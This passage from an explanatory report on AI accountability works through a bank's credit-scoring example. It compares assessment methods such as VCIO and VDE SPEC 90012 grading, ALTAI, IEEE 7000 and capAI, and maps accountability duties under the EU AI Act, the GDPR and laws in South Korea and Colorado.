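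Loi also warned in the response that, whatever the guidelines are called, accountability is pointless if nobody has the information, skills, motivation and time to assess whether a system meets its goals. Much of the information stays inside companies, and experts cannot predict every unfair result before a system is in use. Loi therefore wanted the people affected by AI, as well as experts, to look out for its ethical problems. In the loan case, the customer may be the first to notice that the bank has the wrong employment history, but only an auditor with access to many refusals could establish that the system disadvantages a whole group.

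## Turning the requirement into criteria that can be checked

An auditor with access to thousands of refusals still needs a way to decide whether the bank's accountability is adequate. The statement that someone must answer for a decision is too general to check or grade. Several groups have therefore broken such requirements down into specific questions, each with a set of possible answers. The designers' choice of questions and their method of combining the answers determine whether an assessment covers the treatment of a refused customer.

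### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

One of the most detailed methods is the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. It comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The group brought together engineers, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists under the leadership of VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. For the loan case, the four levels could look like this:

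- Value: a general concern that should guide what people do. Here it is accountability.
- Criterion: a condition that defines when people fulfil or violate the value. One criterion might be that people affected by a decision can get an answer about it.
- Indicator: a sign of whether the system meets the criterion, usually in the form of a question, since assessors can rarely observe a criterion directly. An example is "Is there a channel for questions and complaints?"
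- Observable: something assessors can see or measure that answers the question. The possible answers run from best to worst, for example from a channel open to everyone affected down to no channel at all.

The AI Ethics Impact Group stresses that no level follows logically from the one above it. It illustrates this with a lake, an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. People may agree that the lake should have good water but judge the water by different criteria. Residents who drink it will choose drinking quality, while fishers will probably care more about the food chain that supports the fish. Phosphate concentration is an indicator for both criteria, but a low concentration suits the residents better than the fish, so even a precise measurement doesn't settle which concentration is good.

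Lending records raise the same difficulty. Keeping an application longer makes it easier for an auditor to reconstruct a refusal, but it also means the bank holds personal data that the customer may want deleted. Someone has to decide whether a long storage period should raise or lower the bank's grade.

Each step down the model therefore requires a new value judgement, which is easy to forget once the questions are printed on a form. When two assessors disagree about a grade, sharing documents will help if they have seen different ones, but not if they disagree about what the grade is meant to protect. An organisation that writes its own criteria should record who chose each one and why, so that a later assessor can tell which kind of disagreement it is.

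The group's example for accountability had five criteria and 14 indicators. One question was whether the institutions involved had clarified their responsibilities towards each other. The possible answers, from best to worst, were a clearly defined contract, an agreement documented in another form, an oral agreement and no agreement. The group described its tables as work in progress and too sketchy to use directly.

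### Grading accountability from A to G

Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned the model into a technical specification, VDE SPEC 90012. It provides ready-made questions for five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Assessors grade each answer from A to G, as on an energy label. Accountability has three criteria.

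| Criterion | Indicators | Sample question | What earns an A | What earns a G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes in the life cycle | 4 | Do developers log development and training? | Full logs that name who was responsible and allow earlier versions to be restored, open to all relevant stakeholders | No logs and no information |
| Corporate or institutional liability | 2 | Is there a channel for feedback and information about the system? | A body that can give individual answers and enforce a review of the system | No channel |
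| Responsible human oversight | 5, which depend on the type of human control | Has anyone defined the expertise that users need to judge the results? | The required expertise is documented and fits the system's purpose | No measures |

The other life-cycle indicators cover records of data collection, the ability to reconstruct which software and hardware made up the system, and the monitoring of systems that keep learning in use. These indicators are concrete enough that two assessors with the same records should often reach the same grade. For example, a firm that can reconstruct its system at any point in its life gets an A, and one that can do so only for major releases gets a B.

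The indicators for corporate liability are weaker than their name suggests. One grades how easily people can reach the feedback channel. The channel gets an A if anyone with a justified interest can use it, a B if only the system's users can, a C if access involves conditions such as an extra payment, and an F if only the authorities have access. In the loan case, the users of the scoring system are the bank's staff, so a helpline for loan officers would get a B even though the refused customer could not call it.

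Even an A would not give the customer a new decision. The body behind the channel must be able to enforce a review of the system's characteristics, but it does not have to reopen an individual refusal. The 2020 version of this criterion covered whether money, insurance or other compensation was available, and the same table included a question about an ombudsperson. The 2022 accountability tables contain neither question. Some of what the customer needs appears under other values. Explanations for affected people count towards transparency, and the chance to correct personal data counts towards privacy.

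Such choices are value judgements, so it matters who made them. The specification lists 17 experts in its project group, of whom nine came from BASF, Siemens and SAP and none from a consumer organisation.

### How a missing complaints channel becomes a C

To combine the grades, assessors convert each letter to a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. They average the indicators under each criterion, round the result to a whole number and convert it back to a letter. They then do the same with the criteria, which all have equal weight, to get a grade for the value.

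Suppose that in the loan case, the software firm keeps excellent records and a loan officer who understands the scoring system makes the final decision on each application, but nobody has set up a channel for questions or complaints.

| Criterion | Invented grades | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes in the life cycle | A, A, B, B | (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, rounded to 1 | B |
| Corporate or institutional liability | G, G | (6 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6 | G |
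| Responsible human oversight | A for each indicator that applies | 0 | A |
| **Accountability** | B, G, A | (1 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2.33, rounded to 2 | **C** |

The system gets a C for accountability even though the refused customer has nobody to complain to. The grade could also be a D, because assessors must round to the "next integer", a term the specification doesn't define. In its worked example, 0.5 becomes 1, which fits both rounding to the nearest whole number and always rounding up. Assessors who use the method should state which rule they applied.

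The averaging matters more than the rounding. If the firm improved its records enough to get an A on the life-cycle criterion too, the average would be exactly 2, which is a C under either rule. Any product can therefore fail one of the three accountability criteria completely and still get a C if it does well enough on the other two.

Averaging the letter grades assumes that they are equally far apart, so that losing the ability to restore an old version of the software counts as much as closing a feedback channel to the last people who could use it. It also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. This is plausible for two kinds of technical record, which may partly duplicate each other, but the firm's logs do not help a customer who cannot ask anyone to consult them.

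The AI Ethics Impact Group had been more cautious. It described indicators as necessary conditions that cannot replace one another. It accepted that a high grade might sometimes make up for a low one, but also that a grade below an agreed boundary might have a "killer" effect. VDE SPEC 90012 is stricter about systems with several parts. If a product uses one well-documented dataset and one badly documented one, assessors use the lower grade. Hauschke and Hildebrandt could have applied the same rule to criteria.

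An overall grade is still useful to a buyer comparing dozens of products, so the simplest remedy is to publish the criterion grades next to it. "B, G, A" fits on a label as easily as "C", and the bank's purchasing team could see from it which criteria to look into.

### Minimum grades and negative anchors

The specification uses negative anchors to prevent certain failures from being hidden by an average. A negative anchor is an indicator for which a G gives the whole criterion a G. Suppose that the firm's life-cycle grades were A, A, A and G, with the G given because it kept no training logs. The average would be 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. If the logs were a negative anchor, the criterion would get a G.

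Hauschke and Hildebrandt define negative anchors but do not mark any of the accountability indicators as one. Adding one would not help in the loan case, because the criterion that covers the complaints channel already has a G. The averaging at the next level up causes the problem, and anchors have no effect there.

The specification does not set a minimum grade, but companies, users and public authorities can, and it would help if they did. The minimum should apply to each criterion rather than to accountability as a whole. The scoring system would fail if a financial supervisor required at least a C on every criterion, but under the more generous rounding rule it would pass if the supervisor required only an overall C for accountability.

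How high the minimum should be depends on the use. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a separate risk matrix based on how severe the potential harm is and how much the affected people depend on the decision. A customer with one possible lender, for example, depends more on the credit score than a customer with ten. The matrix places each use in one of five classes, from class 0, which needs no ethical requirements, to class 4, where nobody should use an automated system. Regulators could then require better grades in the higher classes. Under this approach, assessors can describe a system, while regulators and users decide what is acceptable.

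In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) extend the model to "VPCIO" by inserting principles between values and criteria. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action. They move accountability from the values to the principles but keep its three criteria from the VDE specification. They are more original on failure, arguing that a D rating is already unacceptable for some systems and asking whether a failed anchor should also lower the ratings of the levels above it.

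Their test cases are fictional. In one, a robot that searches for radiological hazards has only partly defined protections against attack, which earns a D. Ordinary averaging still gives the robot a B for the value of well-being, but if the failure carries upwards, it gets a D at every level. In another, the robot detects only 50 per cent of people of colour, compared with 95 per cent of most other people. Martin and colleagues think this failure should count against the whole value, because lives may depend on detection. They consider ordinary averaging defensible for a face-swapping app that works badly on some skin tones, as long as users can see the low grade for non-discrimination.

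If the failure were carried upwards, the scoring system's grade would change from C to G. Refusing a loan is less serious than missing a person in a radiation zone and more serious than producing a bad picture, so the two examples do not settle which rule a lender should follow. Who chooses the rule, and when, may matter more. Martin and colleagues assume that a separate body defines the anchors. If the bank could choose the anchors after seeing its grades, it would have a reason to leave out the complaints channel.

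### Three other routes

Fixed grades work best for comparing finished products. They also suit organisations that buy components, because a supplier can prove the grades for its own part and the buyer can reuse them without checking again. The software firm could prove the grade for its life-cycle records, but not for a complaints channel that only the bank can set up. Organisations at other stages may find one of three alternatives more useful.

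The HLEG's questionnaire, ALTAI, is the easiest to start with. An online version produces a chart of scores for the seven requirements and a list of recommendations. ALTAI suits a team that has not yet discussed who is responsible for what. Unlike the VDE specification, it does not define which answer earns which grade, so assessors have to decide what counts as adequate.

IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, describes a process for designing new systems. A team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then consults some of those people about the benefits and harms they expect, the system's likely effects on people's character, and the duties involved. The team groups and ranks the values that emerge, and derives "ethical value requirements" from them. It turns these into technical and organisational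 requirements, which it checks for risks. A value register records the decisions, so a reviewer can trace a feature of the finished product back to the value behind it.

This gives the people affected more influence than a fixed list does, but the result depends on whom the team consults. If the software firm spoke only to banks, it might hear a lot about speed and accuracy and nothing about complaints. The standard does not require the team to list accountability or reach a particular grade for it. The standard also comes too late for the bank, which is buying a system that already exists.

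Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, designed a protocol for companies that need to show that a high-risk system complies with the EU's AI Act. It follows the system through five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage, reviewers look at whether the organisation is aware of possible failures and has the resources to prevent, respond to and correct them. The procedure has three outputs:

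- An internal review protocol contains the detailed assessment. Access is restricted, but the organisation may disclose it under a contract or in a legal dispute, as it would its accounts.
- A summary datasheet contains the information that the Act requires for a public database of high-risk systems.
- An external scorecard summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and other stakeholders.

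The protocol covers a system's whole life and requires the organisation to state any trade-offs explicitly. Most of the evidence stays in the restricted document, which weakens the protocol as a tool for accountability. Floridi and colleagues also describe the scorecard inconsistently, both as optional and as something the organisation should give to everyone concerned. They wrote version 1.0 in March 2022 for the draft Act, so a company would have to check each step against the final law.

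| Route | Best suited to | Result | Main weakness for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Comparing finished products | Grades from A to G | Good records can offset a missing complaints channel |
| ALTAI | A first discussion in a mixed team | Scores and recommendations | Assessors set their own standard |
| IEEE 7000 | Designing a new system | Requirements that reviewers can trace back to values | The team may leave accountability out |
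| *capAI* | Preparing a high-risk system for legal assessment | A review protocol, a datasheet and a scorecard | The detailed evidence is confidential |

An organisation can combine them. The firm could use IEEE 7000 while designing the scoring system and *capAI* before selling it, and the bank could ask for VDE grades when it chooses a supplier.

### Four assessments of one recommender

A method of this kind should give similar results when different people apply it to the same system. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud of SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, tested this with four separate assessments of a product recommender (*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, 2026). A Norwegian marketplace for second-hand goods had bought the recommender from a supplier and built it into its platform.

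The researchers specialised in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They studied ALTAI together and practised on one of its seven requirements, comparing notes on the questions they found unclear. Each then completed the whole questionnaire alone. At the company, a senior manager and a senior technical employee completed it together. Scores range from 0 to 4, and those below are approximate because the study reports them as a chart with a description.

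| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Accountability | Low to middling | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Technical robustness | Low to middling | 1.5 | Low | 1 to 1.5 |

The assessors agreed only that technical robustness was low. Their scores for transparency covered the entire scale. Tokas and colleagues conclude that agreement between assessors was low and that nobody should treat the scores as objective measurements. They did not calculate an agreement statistic, and four assessments of a single component would hardly support one.

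The company gave the recommender full marks for transparency, although its own senior staff could not answer several questions about the component's inner workings. It also gave a lower score for accountability than two of the outside analysts did. The form may partly explain these scores. It has no "don't know" option, so assessors without information had to guess, and their guesses look the same on the chart as well-founded answers.

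The study cannot separate the possible causes of disagreement. The analysts lacked the supplier's documentation, found some questions vague and may have held different values. They did not ask the supplier for its confidential documents, because they wanted to work under the conditions buyers usually face. Better documentation would remove some differences but not others, particularly over fairness and social impact, where Tokas and colleagues expect people to disagree even with complete information. This matches the AI Ethics Impact Group's point that every level of an assessment involves judgement.

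Like the marketplace, the bank in the loan case bought its system from someone else. But the researchers warn that neither the scores nor the specific concerns carry over to fields such as banking. They do expect more practical lessons to carry over about which expertise an assessment team needs, which documents it should have and how useful the discussion can be. The analysts found the process valuable for that discussion, but the company called the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender because many questions seemed to be written for firms that develop their own algorithms.

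### The SHAPES health pilots

*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial from SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for older people. The trial included three of the project's seven pilots, because the others had not yet obtained ethics approval or did not complete every phase of the study. The three pilots concerned care for people with neurodegenerative diseases, physical rehabilitation at home and the exchange of health data across borders. One leader from each pilot filled in the online questionnaire, and the researchers then discussed the results with each pilot's team in a workshop.

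Transparency scored best overall and technical robustness worst. Fairness produced the most recommendations (43), 17 of which went to at least two pilots. On accountability, all three pilots received the same one-sentence advice, which was to document and explain any conflict between values when a system makes decisions about people. The advice is sensible, but the three projects are quite different, and it does not specify whom a patient should contact in any of them.

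The recommendations also match the scores poorly. Robustness scored lowest, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations about it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) describes a factory project with a similar mismatch. The tool recommended nothing for human oversight or for social and environmental well-being, although these had the project's lowest scores.

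The tool's design probably explains this. According to Rajamäki and colleagues, one set of questions generates the recommendations, and assessors rate their own compliance in another. A team can therefore give itself a low score without triggering any advice. Tokas and colleagues had a related problem, as they could not trace a recommendation back to the answers behind it. A short list of recommendations from ALTAI does not necessarily mean that little is wrong.

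The SHAPES partners called ALTAI reliable and easy to use, but the trial supports ease of use better than reliability. Each pilot had only one assessor, so the trial could not show whether a second person would have given the same answers. The SINTEF study suggests that they might not have.

*From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) revisits the pilots without collecting new data. It credits ALTAI with bringing health professionals and engineers into the same discussion and with making teams write down previously unstated responsibilities. It also identifies two problems: teams completed the questionnaire once while their systems kept changing, and the results depended heavily on the expertise and incentives of whoever filled it in. The paper describes the assessors as multidisciplinary teams, but in the 2023 study a single leader answered for each pilot, so the evidence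 on how well teams perform is weaker than that description suggests.

Both trials used ALTAI, so they do not show whether assessors would agree with each other more often if they used the VDE specification, which describes each grade separately. More agreement seems likely on questions about logs and version control. It is less likely where the grade depends on phrases such as "justified interest", which the bank and the refused customer could interpret very differently.

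### From a recommendation to something developers can test

Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues used the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) with several development teams and found its recommendations too general to act on (*Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, 2022). An engineer cannot tell what to build from "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", for example. The researchers kept the questionnaire as a basis for discussion and added three steps.

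Before the questionnaire, the team maps everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. It sorts these groups by how much the system could benefit or harm them and how aware they are of this. In the loan case, refused customers can suffer considerable harm and may not know that a score was involved. The team also maps where data comes from and where it goes. Afterwards, it enters each risk in a table with the people most affected, a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5, and a countermeasure.

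Gavornik and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system. The risk that people have no way to avoid identification scored 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the countermeasure was guidance for installers on providing a separate entrance without cameras. A developer or building manager can act on that guidance. But the proposal rests on the group's own experience, and they did not compare teams that used the additions with teams that did not.

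Requirements engineering, the part of software development that turns people's needs into statements developers can build and test, has two practices that would improve all of these methods. Engineers give each requirement an acceptance test, and they record which need it came from and which part of the system meets it. In recent work on AI assessment, Tokas and colleagues similarly want ALTAI to link every recommendation to the answers that triggered it. They also want it to let assessors state how confident they are, and they suggest adapting the questions to each person's role so that, for example, a product manager does not have to guess about training data.

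Martin and colleagues add that one question may need different versions for different people. An operator needs to understand a system's processes and results while it is running. A person affected by it may first need to know that an AI system is involved and what it is for. If assessors use a single question for both groups, they could record the lower of the two grades. The VDE grades let a helpline for loan officers count as a good feedback channel, and this change would prevent that.

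In the loan case, the bank could replace the general question about a feedback channel with a narrower one about whether a refused customer can reach someone with the power to reopen the application. In a hypothetical test, an assessor could draw 20 complaints from the past year and count how many reached such a person within 30 days. The bank and its critics could both check the count, even if they disagreed about whether 15 out of 20 is good enough.

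## Finding the legal obligations that already apply

The bank could start counting the complaints that reach someone with the power to reopen an application and later stop, unless it had a legal duty to continue. Parts of the HLEG's accountability requirement are now EU law, but searching the AI Act for the word "accountability" misses most of them. It is more reliable to take each part of the requirement in turn and look for an article that sets out a duty-holder, a forum, a test and a consequence.

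The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its most extensive duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk example. In the loan case, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but Article 6(3) rules this out for systems that profile people, as credit-scoring systems do.

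The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so older copies have the wrong dates and some outdated articles. The amending law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It lists the changes without reprinting the whole Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the changes in place in its marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This copy is convenient but unofficial. In one footnote, the firm says it is unclear whether a new paragraph in Article 40 replaces the old text, but according to the Official Journal, the paragraph "is added".

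### Recital 27 and its missing definition

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles but impose no duties. *Recital 27* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites the HLEG's guidelines and lists their seven principles, ending with accountability. It then defines each of the first six in a sentence but does not define accountability.

The gap matters because courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles. Recital 27 explains what human oversight is for but doesn't define accountability, so a judge who is unsure what accountability involves would have to go back to the HLEG's guidelines, whose principles the recital describes as non-binding. Some of the HLEG's material on accountability reappears under transparency, which includes traceability and informing affected persons about their rights, but none of the recital's six definitions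 mentions redress.

Under the recital, the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and Article 95 encourages voluntary codes that draw on the EU's ethical guidelines. A company can therefore adopt the HLEG's full account of accountability by signing a code, but no authority can fine it for not signing.

### Where the articles use the word

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for building and monitoring the product. The last of its 13 items, Article 17(1)(m), is "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This item covers accountability inside the company, so the software firm would have to record which manager is responsible for training data, but the item doesn't give the bank or the refused customer a right to question that manager.

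The Digital Omnibus added another mention of accountability, in Article 60a(5)(c). Member states may allow companies to test AI under real-world conditions in products such as vehicles and aircraft, and their rules for these tests must include "effective governance and accountability arrangements". The article does not define these arrangements, so each government has to decide what they are.

Neither provision resembles the HLEG's four parts of accountability, which are auditability, minimising and reporting negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress. The Act includes those parts under other names.

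### From the HLEG's four parts to articles

The table matches each part to the articles closest to it. A market surveillance authority is the national regulator that checks systems on the market, and a notified body is an outside organisation authorised to assess them. "Main fine" means a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. "National penalties" means that the EU has set no penalty amount for that duty and each member state must set its own.

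| HLEG part | Article | Duty-holder | Forum | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | 11, technical documentation | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies | An up-to-date file with the listed contents, completed before sale | Main fine |
| Auditability | 12, record-keeping | Provider | Authorities, on request | The system can log relevant events automatically | Main fine |
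| Auditability | 43, conformity assessment | Provider | For credit scoring, no outside body | The provider completes the assessment before sale | Main fine |
| Negative impacts and trade-offs | 9, risk management | Provider | Market surveillance authority | The remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" | Main fine |
| Negative impacts | 17, quality management | Provider | Market surveillance authority | Written procedures on 13 subjects | Main fine |
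| Negative impacts | 20, corrective action | Provider | Deployers and, where there is a risk, authorities | Immediate action once the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules | Main fine |
| Negative impacts | 26, use of the system | Deployer | Provider and market surveillance authority | Following instructions, monitoring, keeping logs and informing affected persons | Main fine |
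| Negative impacts | 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and some insurers | Market surveillance authority | Six listed elements, completed before first use | National penalties |
| Negative impacts | 73, serious incidents | Provider | Market surveillance authority | A report within the deadline | National penalties |
| Negative impacts | 87, whistle-blowers | Organisations covered by the EU's whistle-blower directive | The bodies that receive reports under that directive | Protection for people who report infringements | Penalties under whistle-blower law |
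| Redress | 85, complaints | Market surveillance authority | None named | The authority takes the complaint into account | None in this article |
| Redress | 86, explanation | Deployer | Affected person | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | National penalties |

Finding the penalty for breaching an obligation can take several steps. For example, the Act's list of fines does not include Article 9, on risk management, but it does include Article 16, which obliges providers to meet all the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A provider who neglects risk management therefore breaches Article 16 and risks the main fine.

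Failing to report a serious incident does not lead to a fine by any such route. Article 17 requires a provider to have a reporting procedure, and Article 16 covers that duty. The EU has therefore set a fine for lacking the procedure, but it has left member states to decide what happens to a provider that has one and does not use it.

The Act is far more specific than the HLEG's guidelines, which had no test of compliance. Most rows have all four elements. The two rows on redress are the weakest.

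### What the legislators dropped or narrowed

On **auditability**, the Act requires much less independence than the HLEG, which wanted systems that affect fundamental rights to be open to independent audit. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own product. Among the Act's listed uses, only some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need assessment by a notified body. Authorities can still inspect the provider's documents later.

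The Act covers **negative impacts** best, since it turns a general aim into duties with set dates for named parties. But under Article 9(3), the provider need only manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The software firm would have to examine whether its score disadvantages people with short employment histories. The bank's own assessment under Article 27 covers harm from its choice of minimum score. The bank must also monitor the system, but Article 26(5) treats a bank that follows existing EU rules on financial governance as having done so.

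**Trade-offs** remain in the Act mainly as something providers must document. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions, whereas the HLEG's version also covered conflicts between ethical principles. The HLEG also ruled out proceeding without an acceptable trade-off. The closest equivalent is Article 9(5), under which a provider cannot lawfully sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the provider is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority may never review that judgement.

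**Redress** is the part of accountability that the law weakens most. The refused customer can complain to an authority and ask the bank for an explanation, but neither of the articles granting these rights entitles the customer to compensation or a new decision. Article 27 requires the bank to describe its complaint mechanisms in its impact assessment but sets no standard for how well they must work.

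The HLEG also addressed every AI system, but nearly all the duties in the table apply only to high-risk ones. For example, they don't require a shop that uses AI to recommend products to explain its recommendations.

### Fines and who imposes them

Article 99 sets three levels of fine. In each case the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7 per cent for using or selling a prohibited system.
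- €15 million or 3 per cent for breaking the main duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain.
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The Digital Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

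Suppose that the bank has an annual turnover of €2 billion and the software firm has €20 million. The bank's maximum fine would be €60 million, three per cent of its turnover, because that is higher than €15 million. The firm's would be €600,000, also three per cent of its turnover, because the lower figure applies to small companies. This is a problem for deterrence, because the firm may be the only party able to correct a fault in the model, yet its maximum fine is one-hundredth of the bank's.

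National authorities enforce most of these rules. Under Article 74(6), the authority for a bank is normally its financial supervisor, which already knows how the bank makes lending decisions. When setting a fine, the supervisor must consider how many people the infringement affected and what the bank did to reduce the harm. The bank therefore has a financial reason to remedy harm to customers it refused, although they receive none of the fine.

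The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since the Digital Omnibus, it also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99. One of these companies could therefore face an EU-level fine for unlawfully refusing to explain a decision, while a bank that did the same would face whatever penalty its own country had chosen to impose.

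### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
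| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

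Sources differ on when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

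The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the refused customer may not yet be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, because that right depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed.

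The transitional rule in Article 111 is a further obstacle. If a provider places a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act's rules for it apply only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. According to the Official Journal text, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same type and model under the earlier rules. The software firm could therefore sell its scoring system to one bank in November 2027 and to others for years afterwards, and neither the firm nor the banks would have to meet the high-risk duties as long as the design stayed the same.

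The practical effect depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders usually need to update their models as the economy changes. A new design would bring a system under the Act, but it is less clear whether retraining the same design on newer repayment records would. The bank should ask the firm when it first sold the model and what it has changed since, because the answers may determine whether most of the table applies.

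### The missing standards

The delay came partly from the lack of technical standards. The Act often requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without giving a number, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that has been cited in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The authority would then need a reason to conclude otherwise.

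According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. One standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development.

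In recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislators also blamed late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Of the four elements of an obligation, the high-risk duties had a duty-holder and a consequence by mid-2026, but they lacked a working forum in some countries and an agreed test nearly everywhere. A provider could still have complied by developing and defending its own methods, but it would have had little idea whether an authority would accept them.

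The first standard to appear covers the quality management system, which includes the accountability framework in Article 17(1)(m). Companies will therefore get detailed advice on assigning responsibilities to staff before they get it on several of the AI system's technical properties.

### A duty that already binds the bank

The bank already has to answer to someone before December 2027, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost entirely unaffected. Article 5(1) of the GDPR sets principles for handling personal data, such as fairness, accuracy and keeping no more data than necessary. Article 5(2), headed "accountability", makes the controller responsible for complying with these principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it does. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, which for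 the lending decision is the bank.

Article 24 requires the controller to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the law and can demonstrate that it does. The controller must review these measures when necessary. The measures depend on the nature of the processing and the risks to people, so a bank that scores thousands of applicants needs more thorough records than a bakery with a mailing list.

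Article 5(2) requires the bank to "be able to demonstrate" that it complies, so the bank must produce the evidence. Usually the person accusing a company of breaking a rule has to do this, but a refused customer cannot see how the bank checks employment histories. The data protection authority can ask the bank to show how it keeps these histories accurate. If the bank has no records of its checks, it breaches the accountability duty even if every history is correct.

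This shift also applies in court. After a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency led to a claim for damages, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The claimant must still prove that they suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. In the loan case, the bank would have to justify how it handled the data, but the customer would still have to prove that the mistake harmed them.

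Article 5(2) has all four elements of an obligation. The bank owes the duty, the data protection authority is the forum, and the test is whether the bank can show that it follows the principles. The sanction is a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With the invented turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €80 million, more than the main fine under the AI Act.

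The GDPR applies only to personal data, and it does not specify how accurate a credit-scoring model should be or who should oversee it. Its test is also broad, so a bank may produce a lot of paperwork without knowing whether it is enough. But an organisation that waits for the AI Act before keeping records of its automated decisions has probably misunderstood its current duties.

The Digital Omnibus eased the conflict between equality law and data protection over recording applicants' ethnicity. The new Article 4a lets deployers as well as providers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article does not oblige deployers to test for bias.

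### How other countries make the move

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest of the three to the EU's approach. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, must have plans for managing risk and explaining results, provide human supervision, and document what they have done. People affected by the AI should also be able to receive a meaningful explanation, as far as technically and reasonably possible. These duties took effect sooner than the EU's, but the penalties are much smaller. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly €18,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

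Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with impact assessments and risk management programmes. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and, with it, much of the preventive part of accountability. It concentrates on duties that a refused applicant would notice: telling people about automated decisions, explaining adverse ones, and letting people correct data and request human review.

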